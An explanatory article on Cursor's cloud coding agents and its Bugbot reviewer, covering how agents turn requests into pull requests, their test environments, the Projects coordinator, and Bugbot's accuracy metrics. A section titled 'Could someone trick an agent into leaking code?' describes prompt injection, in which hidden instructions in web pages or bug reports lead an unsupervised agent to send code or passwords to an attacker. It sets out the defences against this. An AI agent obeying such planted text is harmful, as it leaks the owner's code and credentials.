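# Cursor's Background Agents and Bugbot: Coding Agents That Work in the Cloud

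## What did Cursor launch in 2025?

Cursor is a code editor built around artificial intelligence. It is a type of program called an integrated development environment (IDE), which lets programmers write, run and correct code in one window. Its maker, Anysphere, is a San Francisco company founded in 2022 by four people who had met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anysphere built Cursor on top of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free and widely used editor, and launched it in 2023.

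In 2025 Anysphere launched two Cursor products that work outside the editor window. The Background Agent, later renamed the cloud agent, carries out a programming task on a remote machine while the user does something else. Bugbot examines proposed changes to a program and comments on probable errors. SpaceX has owned Anysphere since August 2026, and the editor has been called Grok Build since 30 November 2026.

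Both products fit into the way teams usually change software. A project's code sits in a repository, which stores the files and the history of their changes. Programmers on a team usually edit a separate copy of the code, called a branch, instead of the main code. They then open a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that others can inspect. Colleagues comment on it and the author revises it. Once the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the PR, which adds its changes to the main code. Much of this happens on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories.

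### One bug, three ways of working

Suppose a customer at an online shop uses a €20 voucher on a €15 order, and the checkout page shows a total of minus €5. The fix is to stop the total from going below zero. The code that produces invoices contains the same faulty line.

With autocomplete, the developer finds the faulty line and starts typing the correction, and the editor suggests the rest in grey. Cursor calls the feature Tab, after the key that accepts the suggestion. The Tab model that Anysphere released in May 2025 could also suggest changes across several files, so after a fix to the checkout it might suggest the matching fix to the invoices. The developer still has to find the bug, test the result and open the PR.

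A coding agent does more of the job. It is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results until a programming task is done. For example, the developer types "order totals must never go below zero" into a panel beside the code. The agent searches the repository, changes the two relevant lines and runs the project's tests. The developer watches and can step in to point out that refunds use the same calculation and should go below zero. The agent works on the developer's own computer, in the files the developer is using. A second agent fixing another bug in those files could easily make changes that conflict with the first agent's.

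Asynchronous work means handing a task to an agent and returning later to the result. The developer sends the same sentence to a cloud agent and turns to something else. The agent works on a virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software and isolated from others on the same hardware. It edits and tests its own copy of the repository there, then opens a PR. The developer can give ten bugs to ten agents at once, and they keep working when the developer's laptop is shut. But nobody is watching when the agent gets to the refunds, so unless the original request mentioned them, the mistake will surface only when someone reads the PR or, after the merge, when a customer's refund fails. The developer's effort shifts to writing a precise request and checking the result.

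### The launches, May to July 2025

Anysphere first offered the Background Agent as a preview in version 0.50 of the editor. Cursor's *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit* (2025), the release notes for that version, is dated 10 May. The company was still rolling out the preview gradually, and it publicised the version on X on 21 May. Users with access could turn the feature on in the beta settings and run many agents in parallel, each in its own remote environment. They could check an agent's progress, send it further instructions or take over its work at any time. Asif (2025), a co-founder of Anysphere, wrote on X that users could interact with an agent "in a remote copy of Cursor".

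Cursor made modest claims for the preview, writing that its own staff had found background agents useful for fixing nits (trivial faults), for investigations, and for first drafts of medium-sized pull requests. The voucher bug would have been a typical task.

Cursor released version 1.0 on 4 June, according to Cursor Fan's *Cursor 1.0* (2025), an unofficial copy of the changelog. In its official notes, *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*, Cursor announced that users could now start a background agent by clicking a cloud icon in the chat panel, unless they had turned on privacy mode, a setting that limits what Anysphere may do with their code. The company promised those users access soon.

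The same release introduced Bugbot, which reviewed PRs automatically and left a GitHub comment next to the proposed change when it found a problem. A "Fix in Cursor" link in the comment opened the editor with a prefilled prompt to fix the problem. On the voucher PR, a useful comment would have been that the new lower limit also affects refunds. Bugbot launched in beta, and Anysphere made it generally available on 24 July 2025.

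Between those two dates, the company let users start agents from new places. The first was Slack, the workplace chat service, in version 1.1, which Cursor Fan's *Cursor 1.1* (2025) dates to 12 June. Once an administrator had connected the two services, anyone in a conversation could mention @Cursor with a request. Cursor's *Background Agents in Slack* explains that the agent read the whole thread before starting, so the request could be short. If a support worker had pasted in a customer's complaint and a developer had replied that vouchers were probably to blame, "@Cursor fix this" might be enough. The agent then created a PR on GitHub and posted links to the finished work in Slack. A user could also ask it to investigate a problem and answer a question. The default model, repository and branch were set in advance, so the user did not have to open an editor.

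On 30 June Anysphere launched a web app for its agents. It ran in computer and phone browsers, and users could also install it on a phone's home screen, where it behaved much like an ordinary app. They typed in a task, and could attach images such as a screenshot of the negative total. The agent then worked on its own. When it finished, they could review the changes and open a PR in the browser. They could also share an agent's run with colleagues, who could continue the work in the editor.

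The web app also let users give one task to several agents and, according to Cursor's announcement, compare results from different models. Running several agents uses more computing time and gives the user more results to read, so it would be wasteful for the voucher bug. It makes more sense for a task with many acceptable solutions, such as redesigning the checkout page, where the user can look at three attempts and keep one.

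The announcement came seven weeks after the May preview and suggested heavier work: refactors (reorganising code without changing what it does), whole test suites, and migrations from one technology to another. In both, Anysphere listed tasks it was ready to recommend but gave no success rates.

Later in 2025, version 1.5 added an integration with Linear, a service teams use to track bugs and planned features. Users could now delegate a bug or feature directly to a background agent.

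Anysphere already had competitors. Cognition, another San Francisco company, had announced its asynchronous agent Devin in March 2024. *Cursor launches a web app to manage AI coding agents*, a TechCrunch article reposted by aggregoctt, likened Cursor's Slack integration to the way Devin worked. OpenAI released a preview of Codex, which also worked on tasks in the cloud, on 16 May 2025, between Cursor's release notes and its announcement on X. Unlike Cognition and OpenAI, Anysphere had a popular editor, into which a developer could pull a half-finished task and complete it by hand.

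### From Background Agent to Grok Build

Anysphere kept changing its products after that first summer. In October 2025 it released Composer, its own model for agents. Bloomberg Law's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025) reports that the company describes Composer as meant to carry out complicated software tasks from start to finish, largely without help. Anysphere also renamed "Background Agent" to "cloud agent", after where the agent runs.

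Cursor 3, released in April 2026, reorganized the program around agents. Its main addition, the Agents Window, let a developer run many agents in parallel across different repositories, some in the cloud and others on the developer's own computer. Each local agent could have a separate working copy of the code, called a worktree, so that their edits did not collide, which removed one of the limits on local agents in 2025. Cursor's release notes also list a command that runs one task on several models, each in its own worktree, and compares the results. A small update soon afterwards let users view several agents' conversations side by side in the window.

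Users could still switch back to the traditional editor or keep it open alongside the new window, but Anysphere removed cloud agents from the editor and left them in the new window. In June 2026 the company added an iPhone app that lets customers with a paid account and linked repositories start and supervise agents, according to Collab365's *Cursor ships iOS app for controlling its AI coding agents*.

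By then Anysphere was about to be sold. In mid-2025 investors had put $900 million into the company at a valuation of $9.9 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Anysphere’s Cursor brings AI coding agents to web and mobile browsers*, 2025). In April 2026 Anysphere announced a partnership with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the artificial intelligence arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, to train its models faster. On 16 June SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere for $60 billion, about six times its valuation a year earlier. SpaceX would pay entirely in its own shares, which had begun trading only days before (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026).

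The merger took effect on 14 August 2026 and made Anysphere a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. Cursor said in a statement that the main benefit was computing power, since access to SpaceX's processors would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue between the closing of its sale to SpaceX and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on SpaceX's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Over 48 days, that is a rate of roughly $4.6 billion a year. The figure covers everything Cursor sells, so it doesn't show how much customers spend on cloud agents or Bugbot.

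On 30 November 2026, SpaceX's AI unit, by then called SpaceXSI, retired the Cursor name and renamed the desktop program Grok Build. The unit already used that name for a coding tool that runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. That tool now uses Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to files and commands. Faisal (2026) noted in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* that existing sessions and the editor work as before, but developers who summon an agent by writing @Cursor have until 7 December to switch to @Build. SpaceXSI rewrote the Agents Window at the same time. It says the new version is three times as responsive and can run dozens or even hundreds of agents in parallel.

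The change of owner has also made it less certain which models Cursor can offer. Since June 2025 Anysphere had invited customers to try one task on several models and keep the best result, which requires rival companies to keep supplying their models. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It has since postponed the cutoff without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), so the models remain available for now.

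## How does a cloud agent turn a request into a pull request?

### From a Slack message to a merged change

Replying "@Cursor fix this" to the voucher complaint in Slack is enough to start an agent if the shop has already given Cursor access to its code. An administrator installs Cursor's app on the company's GitHub account and chooses which repositories it may reach. Each developer then connects a personal GitHub account. According to Cursor's *Security overview*, an agent can reach only the repositories that the developer who started it could already reach.

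Nobody in the thread has named a repository, so the software has to pick one. According to Cursor's *Slack*, the guide to the integration, it looks for names and keywords in the message, then at the repositories the developer has used recently, then at rules the team has written (for example, that "checkout" means the shop's website). If nothing matches, it uses a default. In 2025 a user complained on Cursor's forum that the Slack agent always answered with the wrong repository, whatever the instructions. A menu in Slack now lets the developer restart the same request on a different repository.

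Cursor then creates a virtual machine for this agent alone. It runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and starts from a saved environment, which is a copy of a disk that already holds the repository and the other software the shop's code needs. According to Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup*, an agent can set up this environment by installing everything in under ten minutes while a developer watches, or a developer can write a Dockerfile, a text file that lists what to install. Cursor prepares the disk in the background and calls the result a Build. If a new Build fails, agents keep using the last one that worked.

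A Build stores files but no running programs, so the team also lists commands that start the shop's database and web server each time. One environment can hold up to 300 repositories, according to Cursor's *Cloud Agent Canvases and Environment Improvements* of October 2026, so the agent could fix the checkout and the invoices together even if the shop kept them in separate repositories.

The agent works on a separate branch, according to Cursor's *Cloud Agents*. For a bug fix, it first posts a short plan in the Slack thread, then edits the code and runs the tests. Unlike the agent in the editor, it runs commands without asking. Ma explains in *What we've learned building cloud agents*, a May 2026 look back at the first year, that a cloud agent that stopped for permission could wait for hours before anyone checked on it.

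The developer can still step in. A reply in the thread gives the agent a further instruction, for example that refunds may go below zero. An "Open in Cursor" button opens the session on the developer's laptop while the agent keeps working in its VM. Cursor can also forward the running shop to the laptop so that the developer can try the checkout there. Cursor's *Capabilities* describes a more direct method, in which the developer takes over the VM's mouse and keyboard and later hands them back. To finish the job by hand, the developer can copy the agent's branch to the laptop. A developer can also send a task from the laptop to the cloud.

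When the agent finishes, it uploads its branch and opens a draft PR. Many teams have automated checks that run on every PR. If one fails, the agent tries to fix the cause, up to ten times per PR. It doesn't attempt a fix if a person has since added a commit (a saved set of changes) to the branch, or if the check was already failing before the agent changed the code. For now, these automatic fixes work only for customers on team plans who run their checks on GitHub's own service. An agent can also pause, then resume when a reviewer comments.

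Cursor's stated rule is that a person must review a change before it merges, but the agent can do the merging. In an illustration on Cursor's *Code where you communicate*, a colleague approves a change in the Slack thread and tells the agent to merge it, and the agent does. The team decides how closely the reviewer reads the code. Cursor later deletes the idle VM, but by default it keeps the conversation indefinitely and the disk copies until they have gone unused for 90 days.

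### Agents that test their own work

The agents of 2025 also had their own machines, but they often lacked a working copy of the project. Jonas Nelle, who works on cloud agents at Cursor, said in *Cursor's Third Era*, a March 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, that the earlier VMs were typically blank, so an agent could read and write code but couldn't check that it was right. Users could improve on this by connecting a repository and then configuring an installation step, as the software company madewithlove describes in *Using Cursor background agents*, its account of the 2025 version. But even an agent that could run the shop's tests had no way to look at the checkout page.

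The early agents were also unreliable. Ma writes that the beta often ran at "one 9" of reliability, or about 90%. Anysphere then moved the agents to Temporal, a system that resumes interrupted work after a machine or a model provider fails, and reliability rose above 99%. Anysphere also gave the model more control. At first, the surrounding software checked the agent's work after every task and forced it to save and upload the result. As models improved, Anysphere turned many of these fixed steps into tools that the agent could decide when to use.

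In February 2026 Anysphere gave the agents control of a desktop and a browser. *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, by Nelle and Robbins, describes agents that start the program they have changed, click through it and attach videos, screenshots and logs to the PR. The voucher agent could now open the shop, apply the €20 voucher to the €15 order and film the total coming out at zero.

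Anysphere gives examples of this kind from its own work. One agent changed a label that reports errors in a file, then opened a faulty file and a clean one to check both versions of the text. Another spent 45 minutes going through Cursor's documentation site, trying the search box, the menus and the colour themes. Nelle told Latent Space about an agent that had to test the error message for an oversized entry. Without guidance on how to do so, the agent used the browser's developer tools to fill the field with 5,000 copies of the letter A.

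Recordings are especially useful for bugs that are hard to reproduce. A user can tell the agent to record the bug, fix it, and then record the same steps again. Recordings also make it more practical to give one task to several models. Nelle pointed out that nobody wants to read four versions of a 700-line change, but anyone can watch four twenty-second videos and pick the most promising version.

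A video is limited evidence that a change works, because the agent chooses what to film. A clip of the voucher order would look flawless even if the same change had broken refunds. Nelle said that watching the video doesn't replace reviewing the code, though it is an easier place to start. Testing also takes time (the run Nelle demonstrated had lasted half an hour), so by default agents skip it for simple wording changes. According to Ma, models still weren't quite ready to operate a computer unaided in May 2026. Cursor gives that work to a helper agent with its own instructions and choice of model.

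### Why the environment matters

None of this works unless the shop runs properly inside the VM. A local agent uses what the developer has already installed on the laptop, but someone has to rebuild that setup for a cloud agent. Ma reports that a gap in the environment often produced no crash or error message, only slightly worse work, which people might blame on the model. If the shop's test database were missing, for instance, the agent might submit a plausible fix that it had never run.

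In May 2026, Whitmore, Wetterau and Bradford announced in *Development environments for your cloud agents* that when a configuration failed, Cursor would start the agent on a basic machine and show a clear warning. That kept the agent working, but in exactly the conditions Ma describes. Cursor now falls back on the last successful Build, which is safer.

*How we set up our cloud agent environment* (Hogan and Saripalli, July 2026) describes how Anysphere prepared its own code. Most of its developers use Macs, but the cloud machines run Linux, so the company first had to adapt its tools and setup scripts. The agents could then start work, but they were still bad at running the code, because that required many commands, options and small scripts that the human developers knew from memory.

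Anysphere first wrote the knowledge down in "skills", instruction files that agents consult. This helped only "on the margins", because even when the files listed the right commands, those commands were convoluted and easy to get wrong. So the company built anydev, a tool that can start every part of the system and has built-in help for each command. It also watches long-running processes and restarts them when they fail, so the model no longer has to. At the shop, this would be like replacing a page of instructions for starting the database, the website and a simulated payment service with a single command. Hogan and Saripalli write that after this change agents could run their code reliably, and that cloud agents began to offer real value over local ones.

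A working environment can break when someone changes the code or a password expires. Anysphere gave its agents a set of diagnostic tools, Cursor Cloud MCP, for inspecting setup logs, network rules and the records of other runs. It then built Cloud Doctor, an automation that uses these tools to check regularly for failures, distinguish temporary failures from persistent ones and trace the cause. When Cloud Doctor has a high-confidence fix, it can open a PR. It also reads the records of successful but slow runs. If a misleading instruction caused an agent to do a lot of unnecessary work, Cloud Doctor can rewrite the instruction for the next agent.

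Cloud agents' share of Anysphere's merged PRs has grown to more than half, and Hogan and Saripalli credit much of that growth to the environment. That is plausible, but they don't measure the effect of anydev or Cloud Doctor separately, and the models improved over the same months. Anysphere's business is also building coding agents, and a company with four developers would have less time to rebuild its tools around them.

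### Projects: one agent directing others

One agent is enough to fix a voucher bug, but replacing all the shop's scattered price calculations with a single shared one might take fifty PRs. A developer who started an agent by hand for each PR would have to brief and keep track of all fifty.

In September 2026 Anysphere released Projects, a feature for jobs of this size, in beta. As Lindh explains in *Introducing Projects*, the developer talks to a coordinator, an agent that plans the work and assigns it to other agents but writes no code itself, so it can answer the developer at any time. Projects marked a change of policy, since Nelle had said in March that Anysphere was blocking cloud agents from starting other cloud agents.

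For the price calculations, the coordinator might first send agents to find every place where the shop works out a total. The agents record what they learn in files that Cursor copies to every machine the project uses, including the developer's. If one agent finds that refunds may go below zero, or learns how to start the simulated payment service, later agents can read about it there. Errors in the files would spread the same way. The coordinator then makes a plan and has several agents build and test different parts in parallel. Agents work in the cloud by default, but the coordinator can start one on the developer's laptop when something needs testing there.

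The coordinator can start work without instructions by running on a schedule, following the team's PRs or watching a Slack channel. If the shop had a channel for bug reports, the coordinator could assign an agent to each new report without anyone typing @Cursor. Lindh describes an engineer at Cursor who uses a project to keep the program's visual design consistent. The project scans every new PR, and when it finds the same mistake twice, it adds an automatic rule against that mistake.

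Anysphere expects people to check less as a project goes on. In a long migration, Lindh writes, the developer reviews each PR closely at first, then reviews less as the fixes hold up. This saves time if the later changes resemble the earlier ones. In the shop's case, after forty routine replacements, a reviewer could easily be paying less attention when the forty-first affected refunds.

### Could someone trick an agent into leaking code?

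Cloud agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, such as web pages, bug reports and other people's code. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker could hide instructions in that text, and a language model may follow them as if they came from the user. A developer who approves every command could notice something odd, but a cloud agent runs commands without approval and can reach the internet, so it might send the company's code or passwords to the attacker before anyone checks.

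In the April 2026 version of Cursor's *Security & Network*, Anysphere warned that attackers could trick an agent into uploading code to malicious websites. It repeats the warning in Cursor's *Secrets & Network* and confirms that agents have internet access by default. By contrast, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that Codex's cloud agents have no internet access after the setup stage unless the user turns it on, because of the "elevated security and safety risks".

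Hogan and Saripalli list the safeguards that Anysphere had added by July 2026. One lets a team restrict its agents' outgoing traffic to a list of approved sites, so that a tricked agent has few places to send data. But someone has to turn the restriction on, and individual users can override their team's default unless the company has an Enterprise plan and locks the setting. Even in the strictest mode, agents can still reach Cursor's own services and code-hosting providers. Cursor also warns customers to approve only the exact address to which agents upload their recordings, because approving the whole family of storage addresses around it can undo the protection.

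Anysphere also restricts which repositories an agent can reach. If the voucher agent went wrong, the shop's other repositories would be safe as long as the developer who started the agent couldn't access them either. The restriction can't protect the repository the agent is working on, because the agent needs a full copy of it.

Customers can mark passwords and access keys as Runtime Secrets. Cursor scans the agent's commits for these and blanks them out of the results the model sees, so that the agent can't read them "even if it tries". The agent can still read any credentials stored as ordinary environment variables. Programs in the VM receive the real values of Runtime Secrets, because the shop needs them to contact its payment provider, and anyone using the VM's terminal can see them too. Blanking out credentials also doesn't protect the source code, which may be what the attacker wants.

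Cursor also lists human review as a defence. Review can stop a malicious change from reaching the main code, but it can't prevent a leak, which would happen during the run, before there was a PR to read. Recordings carry a smaller risk. If a team chooses to show them in its GitHub PRs, they are hosted at unguessable web addresses that need no login, so anyone with the link could watch, for example, a demonstration of an unreleased checkout page.

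In its security overview, Cursor argues that cloud agents carry a different risk from local ones, "not a worse one". An agent in an isolated VM can't touch the files on a developer's laptop, and with restricted traffic and few permissions it may be safer than an agent on a laptop with full internet access. The argument holds for a team that has set those restrictions, but by default the agent has open internet access and runs commands without approval.

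## How does Bugbot review code, and how often is it right?

Suppose the agent that fixed the voucher bug has opened its PR, and the new code stops any total from going below zero, even for refunds. Bugbot starts automatically. It reads the diff (the lines the PR adds and removes) and gathers context to work out what the code should do. Kaplan, Danilek and Varma write in *Bugbot 结束公测*, the July 2025 announcement of its general release, that Bugbot looks for logic errors, edge cases (unusual situations the author may have forgotten) and security flaws. If it notices the refund problem, it comments on the line responsible, and the developer can click once to start a cloud agent to fix it.

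Some code changes are mistakes only at a particular company. For example, the checkout code might not show that the shop's accountants need refunds to appear as negative totals. A team can write such facts in BUGBOT.md, a file of instructions that Bugbot consults. *Building a better Bugbot*, Cursor's January 2026 account of the product's development, mentions rules against unsafe migrations and against calling off-limits internal functions.

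A false alarm wastes the minute it takes to read and makes developers less likely to read later comments carefully. If the shop's developers check five comments and find nothing wrong, they will probably skim the sixth, which might be the one about refunds. Anysphere therefore spent the early months adjusting models and prompts until its own engineers trusted the comments.

### From eight readings to one agent

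The first models weren't reliable enough to review a PR in one pass, so Bugbot ran eight passes in parallel, each with the changes in a different random order. It grouped similar findings, discarded any bug that only one pass had found, and merged each group into a single description. It then removed unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings and documentation errors. A second model checked the remaining findings for false positives, and Bugbot posted those it hadn't already reported. *Bug bot efficiency*, a user's post on Cursor's forum, quotes the company's description of this procedure.

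Cursor calls the second step majority voting, although a bug needed only two votes out of eight. To see why voting helps, suppose that one pass has a 50% chance of noticing the refund bug and a 5% chance of raising a particular false alarm (both numbers are invented). If the eight passes are independent, at least two of them will find the bug 96% of the time, and at least two will raise the false alarm only 6% of the time. If one vote were enough, the false alarm would get through 34% of the time. In practice the passes can't have been fully independent, since a model that misreads a function once may well misread it again when it sees the code in a different order, so the extra check by a second model was a sensible precaution.

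The forum user thought the method sounded great but expensive. Anysphere later replaced the fixed sequence with an agent that reasons about the diff, uses tools and decides where to look more closely. At the shop, the agent could find the refunds by searching for everything that uses the changed calculation. Anysphere used to write prompts that restrained the model, because any weak suspicion could become a false alarm. It now encourages the agent to pursue anything suspicious and relies on later checks to discard the mistakes. *Building a better Bugbot* credits this redesign with the biggest improvement in the product's history.

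In June 2026 Anysphere moved Bugbot to Composer 2.5, a version of its own model. Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026) write in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper, and finds 10% more* that 90% of reviews now finish in under three minutes. According to the underlying company figures, given in Digital Applied (2026), the time for a typical review fell from about five minutes to 90 seconds, and bugs found per review rose from 0.56 to 0.62. At that rate, most reviews probably find nothing. Developers can also run Bugbot before they upload their code, or tell it to check only what has changed since its last review, so that it doesn't flag new problems in lines it has already passed.

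### What the resolution rate measures

Anysphere evaluates Bugbot mainly by its resolution rate, the share of flagged problems that the author has fixed by the time the PR is merged. A language model compares Bugbot's comments with the final code and classifies each problem as fixed or not.

Kaplan and colleagues reported that during the 2025 beta, Bugbot reviewed over a million PRs and flagged more than 1.5 million issues, over half of which developers fixed before merging. This share, called the resolution rate, was 52% at the July launch. By January 2026, Anysphere had raised it to over 70% through about 40 major experiments, which used the resolution rate and an internal test called BugBench, and Bugbot was reviewing more than two million PRs a month. In April 2026, Zhao put the rate at 78.13% across 50,310 PRs in public repositories in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*. Smale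 and colleagues gave no new rate for the June version, so it is hard to tell how many of the additional bugs were real.

The rate doesn't measure how many of Bugbot's flags are correct or how many bugs it misses. Suppose Bugbot flags ten problems at the shop in a month and the developers fix seven, for a resolution rate of 70%. Two of the seven are harmless lines that a developer rewrote because that was quicker than disputing the comment. One of the three unfixed problems is the refund bug, which the developer plans to fix in a later PR. Bugbot is therefore right about six of the ten, so its precision is 60%. The same PRs also contain six bugs that Bugbot never flagged. These don't affect the resolution rate, but they mean that Bugbot found six of twelve real bugs, a recall of 50%.

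Zhao is too harsh on Bugbot in calling the unresolved 48% at launch false positives, because a correct warning can also go unresolved. Wired reported in 2025 that Bugbot had commented on an Anysphere engineer's PR, warning that the change would knock Bugbot offline. The engineer went ahead anyway, and Bugbot went down.

The resolution rate can also overstate Bugbot's accuracy, and this risk has probably grown. A person who disagrees with a comment may ignore it, but a cloud agent that resumes work when a reviewer comments can change the code in seconds, whether or not the comment was right. As agents write more of the PRs, a rising resolution rate is weaker evidence of Bugbot's accuracy.

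A company could get this rate close to 100% by flagging only the most obvious bugs. Anysphere doesn't seem to have done so, since *Building a better Bugbot* reports that the number of resolved bugs per PR more than doubled while the rate was rising.

Since April 2026, Bugbot has also been able to learn rules for each repository from developers' downvotes, their replies to its comments, and problems that human reviewers raised and it missed. It drafts rules, tests them on new PRs, and keeps or drops them depending on the response. If a colleague at the shop once wrote "this breaks refunds" on a PR, Bugbot might learn to check refunds in future. The human reviewers' comments are especially valuable because only they reveal bugs that Bugbot missed. According to Zhao, more than 110,000 repositories had the feature turned on and Bugbot had produced over 44,000 rules, or fewer than one for every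 two repositories.

### How Bugbot compares with other reviewers

Zhao's 78% came from a comparison of six products, in which Bugbot scored 15 percentage points higher than Greptile, which came second. Cursor applied the same method to all six, but each product had reviewed different PRs, for customers who had chosen that product. Cursor also chose the measure, and it had spent a year improving Bugbot's score on it.

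Companies that sell AI code reviewers tend to win their own tests. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* cites Greptile, which reported catching 82% of the bugs in a test it designed. When Augment Code, a competitor, tested it on the same five repositories, Greptile scored 45%. DeepSource is a vendor too, but the gap is large enough to justify ignoring most vendor rankings.

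Martian's *Code Review Bench* is a better source. Martian is a research company that says it has no coding tools to sell, and it publishes its data and judging prompts. The benchmark has two tests, and both include Bugbot. The offline test uses 50 PRs from five open-source projects, with a human-checked list of the problems a good reviewer should find. The online test takes recent PRs from GitHub and compares each reviewer's comments with what the developers went on to fix. The online test is harder to cheat because the models can't have seen the PRs in training, but, like the resolution rate, it misses any bug that neither the reviewer nor the developer notices.

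In Martian's first results, from February 2026, Bugbot came fifth, with a precision of 46.2% and a recall of 43.8%, according to CodeAnt AI, a competitor that came third. These numbers are probably from the offline test. If so, fewer than half of Bugbot's comments matched a problem on the list, and it missed more than half of the problems. The precision figure may be a little too low, because a real bug that isn't on the list counts as a false alarm. The sample is also small, at 50 PRs, and the results predate learned rules and Composer 2.5. Still, they make Bugbot look much worse than its resolution rate of over 70% does.

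*Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026) reports that by 30 July 2026 Bugbot was not in the top five of the online test. Martian ranks products by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. CodeRabbit, in fifth place, scored 57.5%, so Bugbot either scored less or wasn't ranked. Butler works for Greptile and so had a reason to publicise the result, but Martian produced the scores.

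Precision in the online test is close in spirit to the resolution rate, since both ask whether developers acted on a comment. The two sets of figures nevertheless look very different:

| Reviewer | Resolution rate, April 2026 (Cursor) | Online precision, July 2026 (Martian) |
|---|---|---|
| Bugbot | 78.1% | Not in the top five |
| Greptile | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| CodeRabbit | 49.0% | 64.9% |
| OpenAI's Codex | 45.1% | 73.3% |

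Some of the difference may be real progress between April and July, but Codex would have had to improve enormously in under four months. The choice of PRs and the strictness of the AI judge probably matter a lot. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit's reviews and found that they accepted 36.4% of its suggestions, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. They often rejected a suggestion because it was invalid or didn't fit the way their project wrote code. Three measurements of CodeRabbit published in 2026 therefore range from 36% to 65%, which also suggests that the method of measurement matters. Cursor measured Bugbot's 78% itself, so the figure is less convincing than an independent one would be.

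### Beyond finding bugs

Bugbot originally left developers to fix the bugs it found. Autofix, which Anysphere released in February 2026, starts a cloud agent on a virtual machine to fix the bug and propose the change. On the voucher PR, Autofix might add an exception for refunds, which the developer could accept without writing any code. Cursor reported at the launch that customers merged over 35% of the proposed changes. Some developers who didn't merge a change will have fixed the same bug in their own way. Autofix also makes the resolution rate harder to interpret, because accepting a ready-made fix takes less effort than deciding whether the bug was real.

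On 19 December 2025, Anysphere agreed to acquire Graphite, whose software helps teams review changes and decide when they are ready to merge. Graphite's customers included Shopify, Snowflake and Figma. The companies didn't disclose the price. Michael Truell, Anysphere's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that Cursor had made writing code much faster, but most teams still reviewed it as they had three years earlier, so review was taking up a growing share of their time. In *Building the future of software development with Cursor*, Lutsky (2025), who runs Graphite, promised that it would remain an independent product. Graphite has since added Cursor's cloud agents, so customers can have an agent change a PR from the page where colleagues are reviewing it.

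In September 2026 Anysphere released two more bots, which Lalkaka presents in *Bots for the last mile* as help with everything that happens after a developer opens a PR. Security Reviewer checks every PR for vulnerabilities, such as passwords saved in the code or web pages that don't check who is making a request. Older security scanners look for suspicious patterns, so they can flag a harmless line that resembles an attack and miss a permission check that stopped running when someone reorganised the code. Security Reviewer instead follows data from where a user enters it to where the program uses it. For each flaw, it describes how an attacker could exploit it and offers a fix. Cursor says that the share of the bot's comments that developers accept rose from 45–50% to 60–70%, while the average review time fell from 4.8 to 3.8 minutes. The acceptance rate, like the resolution rate, doesn't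 measure how many vulnerabilities the bot missed, and those matter most in security.

Rollouts deals with bugs that get past every reviewer. Before the merge, it reads the diff and writes a plan of what to monitor, which the developer can edit. For the voucher PR, the plan might be to check that negative checkout totals disappear and the number of failed refunds stays the same. The plan would also include a note if the shop didn't record failed refunds. Once the new code is live, Rollouts compares these measurements with the earlier ones. If refunds start failing, it identifies the change that likely caused the problem and, depending on the team's settings, alerts the author, pauses the release or prepares a PR that undoes the change. A person still has to approve that PR. Cursor hasn't published figures on how often Rollouts identifies the right change.

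### Should one company both write and check the code?

A customer can now have Anysphere's agent write a change, Bugbot review it, Autofix correct it and Rollouts monitor it in use. One objection is that a company that sells coding agents has little to gain from reporting that they write bad code. Greptile appeals to this worry by advertising itself as an "independent" check on PRs, though it also has a product to sell.

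The more serious objection is technical: an agent that failed to handle refunds when writing the code may also fail to flag the omission when reviewing it. Bugbot has run on Composer 2.5 since June 2026, and customers can also use Composer to write code, so the same model may write and review a PR. Lalkaka writes in *Introducing the Agent SDK* that Bugbot, Security Reviewer and Rollouts also share a software framework.

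Nobody has measured how much this matters for Cursor. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that 8.8% of 2.8 million GitHub PRs by AI agents had received a review from an AI product. Three of the four products it could compare left 58–65% more comments, on average, on PRs by their own agent than on PRs by others. That doesn't look like leniency, but the PRs may have differed in size and difficulty. Cursor wasn't one of the four. The study recorded no case of Cursor reviewing its own agent's work, most likely because the method failed to recognise Bugbot's reviews. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also warn that they can't detect shared blind spots from their data, since they didn't know which models were involved or which bugs the PRs contained. They propose planting known bugs in PRs and testing whether a different model catches more of them.

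GitHub has run a related test on its own reviewer, Copilot. It recently replaced a single strong reviewer with several independent ones and combines their findings, much as Bugbot did in 2025. On a budget of three dollars, using a mix of models instead of one raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%, according to the Korean news report *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026). The test compared groups of reviewers, not pairs of author and reviewer, but it suggests that different models miss different bugs. The gain was modest, and one model would probably have caught most of the same critical bugs.

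Anysphere's closest answer is Truell's case for buying Graphite. Speaking to Fortune about Cursor's experience with writing code and Graphite's with reviewing it, he said, "We think the two together can make something even better." That is an argument for convenience and shared knowledge, and it doesn't address shared blind spots. Customers can reduce the risk by choosing another company's model to write the code or by blocking Composer 2.5, in which case Smale and colleagues say Bugbot switches to the next best model available. As a reviewer, a developer at the shop who knows about refunds would differ even more from the model that wrote the code.

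## Has directing many agents at once worked as Anysphere said it would?

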